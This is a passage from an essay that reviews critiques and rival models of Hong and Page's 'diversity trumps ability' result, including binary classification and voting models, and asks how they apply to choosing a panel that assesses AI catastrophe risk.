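Thompson objects that the simulation shows the benefits of randomness, which computer scientists have long known about, and not of diversity. She built groups that were as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's own measure, and they all did worse than the median of 200 random groups. But that measure is flawed because it depends on the order of the step lengths. Groups that Grim and colleagues chose for coverage instead did better than random ones. Daniel Singer, one of Grim's co-authors, develops this reply in a separate paper. Grim and colleagues also cite Daniel Kuehn as showing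 that Thompson's remaining objections do little to undermine political theorists' use of the result.

Romaniega replies that these defences mainly concern the simulation and that the theorem is still trivial. Thompson is right that the theorem is a poor guide to hiring, but her objection does not apply to the simulation, which uses no copies.

Romaniega also offers a rival theorem, "ability trumps diversity", which uses no copies and lets members reach a deadlock. Members of the able group never make a solution worse, and they often agree. The diverse group has a wider range of approaches but slightly less ability, and the able group does better. He draws no social lesson from this and claims only that the conclusion depends on which assumptions one picks. His own theorem illustrates the point, because assuming that the able group's members never make a solution worse gives that group a large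 advantage.

Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022), in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, accept the proof but doubt that either it or the simulation can settle when diversity is worth a loss of ability. They regard the theorem as a claim about what can happen with very large numbers of agents, which does not help in choosing a panel of ten. When they reran the simulation, the random group had all twelve step lengths in nearly half the cases and lacked more than two in only 13 per cent, so it was winning by trying almost every step length. That cannot be the whole explanation, because when Hong and Page allowed steps of up to 20, ten random agents would have had about 16 of the 20 on average and almost never all of them, yet their lead was larger.

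Reijula and Kuorikoski also object, as do Grim and colleagues, that a circle of random values has no pattern for more able agents to exploit. Reijula and Kuorikoski therefore added a "stairway" of rising values that only agents with the right step lengths can climb. The best agents then generally won, but random groups had a slight advantage when the groups were large and the stairway needed many different steps.

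Reijula and Kuorikoski also tested an older model of Hong and Page's, in which a solution is a string of yes-or-no decisions and a heuristic reverses some of them. When the group started from the same place as in the individual tests and used its heuristics in the same order, the best agents did better. With a random start and order, neither group had a systematic advantage. The result therefore differs between two of Hong and Page's own models. Reijula and Kuorikoski still think it likely that diversity helps groups in various ways, but they want better models and preferably experiments.

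### Questions with two answers

Whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100 is a yes-or-no question, and the theorem cannot apply to a problem with only two solutions. Its difficulty condition requires each agent to have some starting point from which it fails to reach the right answer. With two solutions, that starting point can only be the wrong answer, so every agent would be stuck there. But the diversity condition requires at least one agent to be able to leave it. Duijf's *Diversity and expertise in binary classification problems* cites a proof by John Weymark that Hong and Page's kind of model does not suit yes-or-no questions, and builds a different one.

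In Duijf's model, each person consults several sources and adopts the answer that most of them support. A source can be a measurement, an argument or another person's testimony, and it points to the right answer with some probability. Experts are the people with the best chance of being right, so they tend to consult the same few good sources. The members of a diverse team consult sources that overlap as little as possible.

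Two of Duijf's examples show why either team can win. In both, there are 18 sources, and each team has three people with three sources each. The percentages assume that each team pools its sources, follows the majority and tosses a coin to break ties.

| How often sources are right | Expert team | Diverse team using none of the best four |
|---|---|---|
| Best four 90%, the rest 50% | 97% | 50% |
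| Best four 60%, the rest 59% | 65% | 71% |

The experts have four sources between them, and the diverse team has nine. The extra sources are worthless in the first example, but in the second they are nearly as good as the best, so having more sources helps.

Duijf then simulated teams of nine in which each member had five of 13 or 17 sources. Diverse teams won when the sources were right 70 or 75 per cent of the time on average, and expert teams won at 55 and 60 per cent. At 65 per cent the results were close. It made little difference whether members shared only their opinions or all their evidence. Any two experts disagreed in only 6 to 25 per cent of cases, and the expert team was never more than 1.7 percentage points more accurate than its best member. Expert teams still won when many sources were poor because their members avoided the worst ones.

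Holman and colleagues take their results from the circle model to mean that diversity matters most where people understand a problem poorly, which is the usual reading. In Duijf's model, by contrast, diversity wins mainly when the question is easy or the people are already good at answering it. Someone who thinks AI risk is a hard subject could therefore use the circle model to argue for a diverse panel or Duijf's model to argue for an expert panel.

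Karge (2025), in *When Diversity in Voting Trumps Ability*, considers another kind of likeness, in which voters sometimes follow an opinion leader instead of their own judgement. A group is more diverse if its members follow the leader less. Suppose one group is more competent by λ, and the members of the other are less likely to follow the leader by ε. The more independent group has the better guaranteed chance of choosing correctly if:

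ε ≥ λ(1 − π) / (1 + Δp)

Here π is how often members of the more competent group follow the leader, and Δp is how much more likely members of the less competent group are to back the right answer than a wrong one when they judge for themselves. Suppose this margin is 40 percentage points in the less competent group and 50 in the more competent one, whose members follow the leader 20 per cent of the time. The less competent group then has the better guarantee if its members follow the leader less than about 14 per cent of the time, so deferring about six percentage points less often makes up for a margin that is ten points smaller.

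The guarantee is only a lower bound on the group's chance of success, and it depends mostly on what happens when the leader is wrong. Even so, the model fits a worry safety researchers have expressed, that a few leading thinkers have too much influence on their field. Nobody seems to have measured how often experts defer to these thinkers, so it is unclear whether the experts fall above or below Karge's threshold.

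### Which case AI risk resembles

A panel on AI risk may have to search for ways to make AI safer or to judge how likely a catastrophe is. The circle models the search better than it models the judgment. If small changes to a training method make a system slightly safer, and researchers can measure the difference, they can improve the method step by step, and what they learn on one system should help with the next. The problem would then resemble a smooth circle, where a panel of like-minded experts would do well and a few outsiders would improve it. But methods that work on today's systems might fail suddenly on much more capable ones. The problem would then be rugged, and success now would be a poor guide to success later. Experts disagree about which is true, so calling the problem smooth or rugged is conjecture.

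There is some evidence that forecasting skill carries over. The Good Judgment Project's forecasters had a correlation of 0.65 between one year's accuracy and the next, which falls between the circle's 0.09 at a smoothing factor of 0 and its 0.78 at a factor of 1. The project's superforecaster teams did much better than its ordinary teams, whereas on the circle a random group wins at both factors. This was not a clean test of the model, but it does show that the circle is an unsafe guide to how a real group will perform, even where researchers have measured its members' skill.

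There is much less evidence on AI itself. Someone who forecasts one benchmark well will probably do well on another, but it is unknown whether that person is also better at judging how governments would respond to a dangerous system, or whether such a system would resist control. Skill could carry over among technical questions but not beyond them.

The number of available ways of reasoning is just as hard to determine. Cremer's interviews and the adversarial collaboration both produced long lists of considerations rather than methods, and one person could have thought of many of them. The rule of three doesn't help either, because it compares two lengths on a circle, and nobody knows what would correspond to those lengths in a debate about AI.

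The agents on the circle also have what Landemore calls an "oracle", meaning they can all tell which of two solutions is better. A weak member can therefore waste the group's time but never lead it to a worse solution. A panel can test some proposals for making AI safer, but it can't test an estimate for 2100, so an outsider's mistake about that estimate can sway the panel as much as her insight. This favours people whose suggestions are usually sound, but only if the panel can tell who they are.

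Holman and colleagues say that anyone who uses such models to compare ways of making decisions must show either that the inputs and mechanisms match the real case or that the result holds across all plausible settings. Nobody seems to have done either for AI risk. The finding that comes closest to holding across settings is that mixed groups do well when they compare proposals. A panel could copy this by having its members work out their answers separately before discussing them, and by including some people who learned to think about the problem elsewhere. In the model, however, even randomly chosen members can search the circle well and recognise an improvement. Their closest equivalent on AI risk would be people who understand the subject but approach it differently, not people chosen because they know nothing about it.
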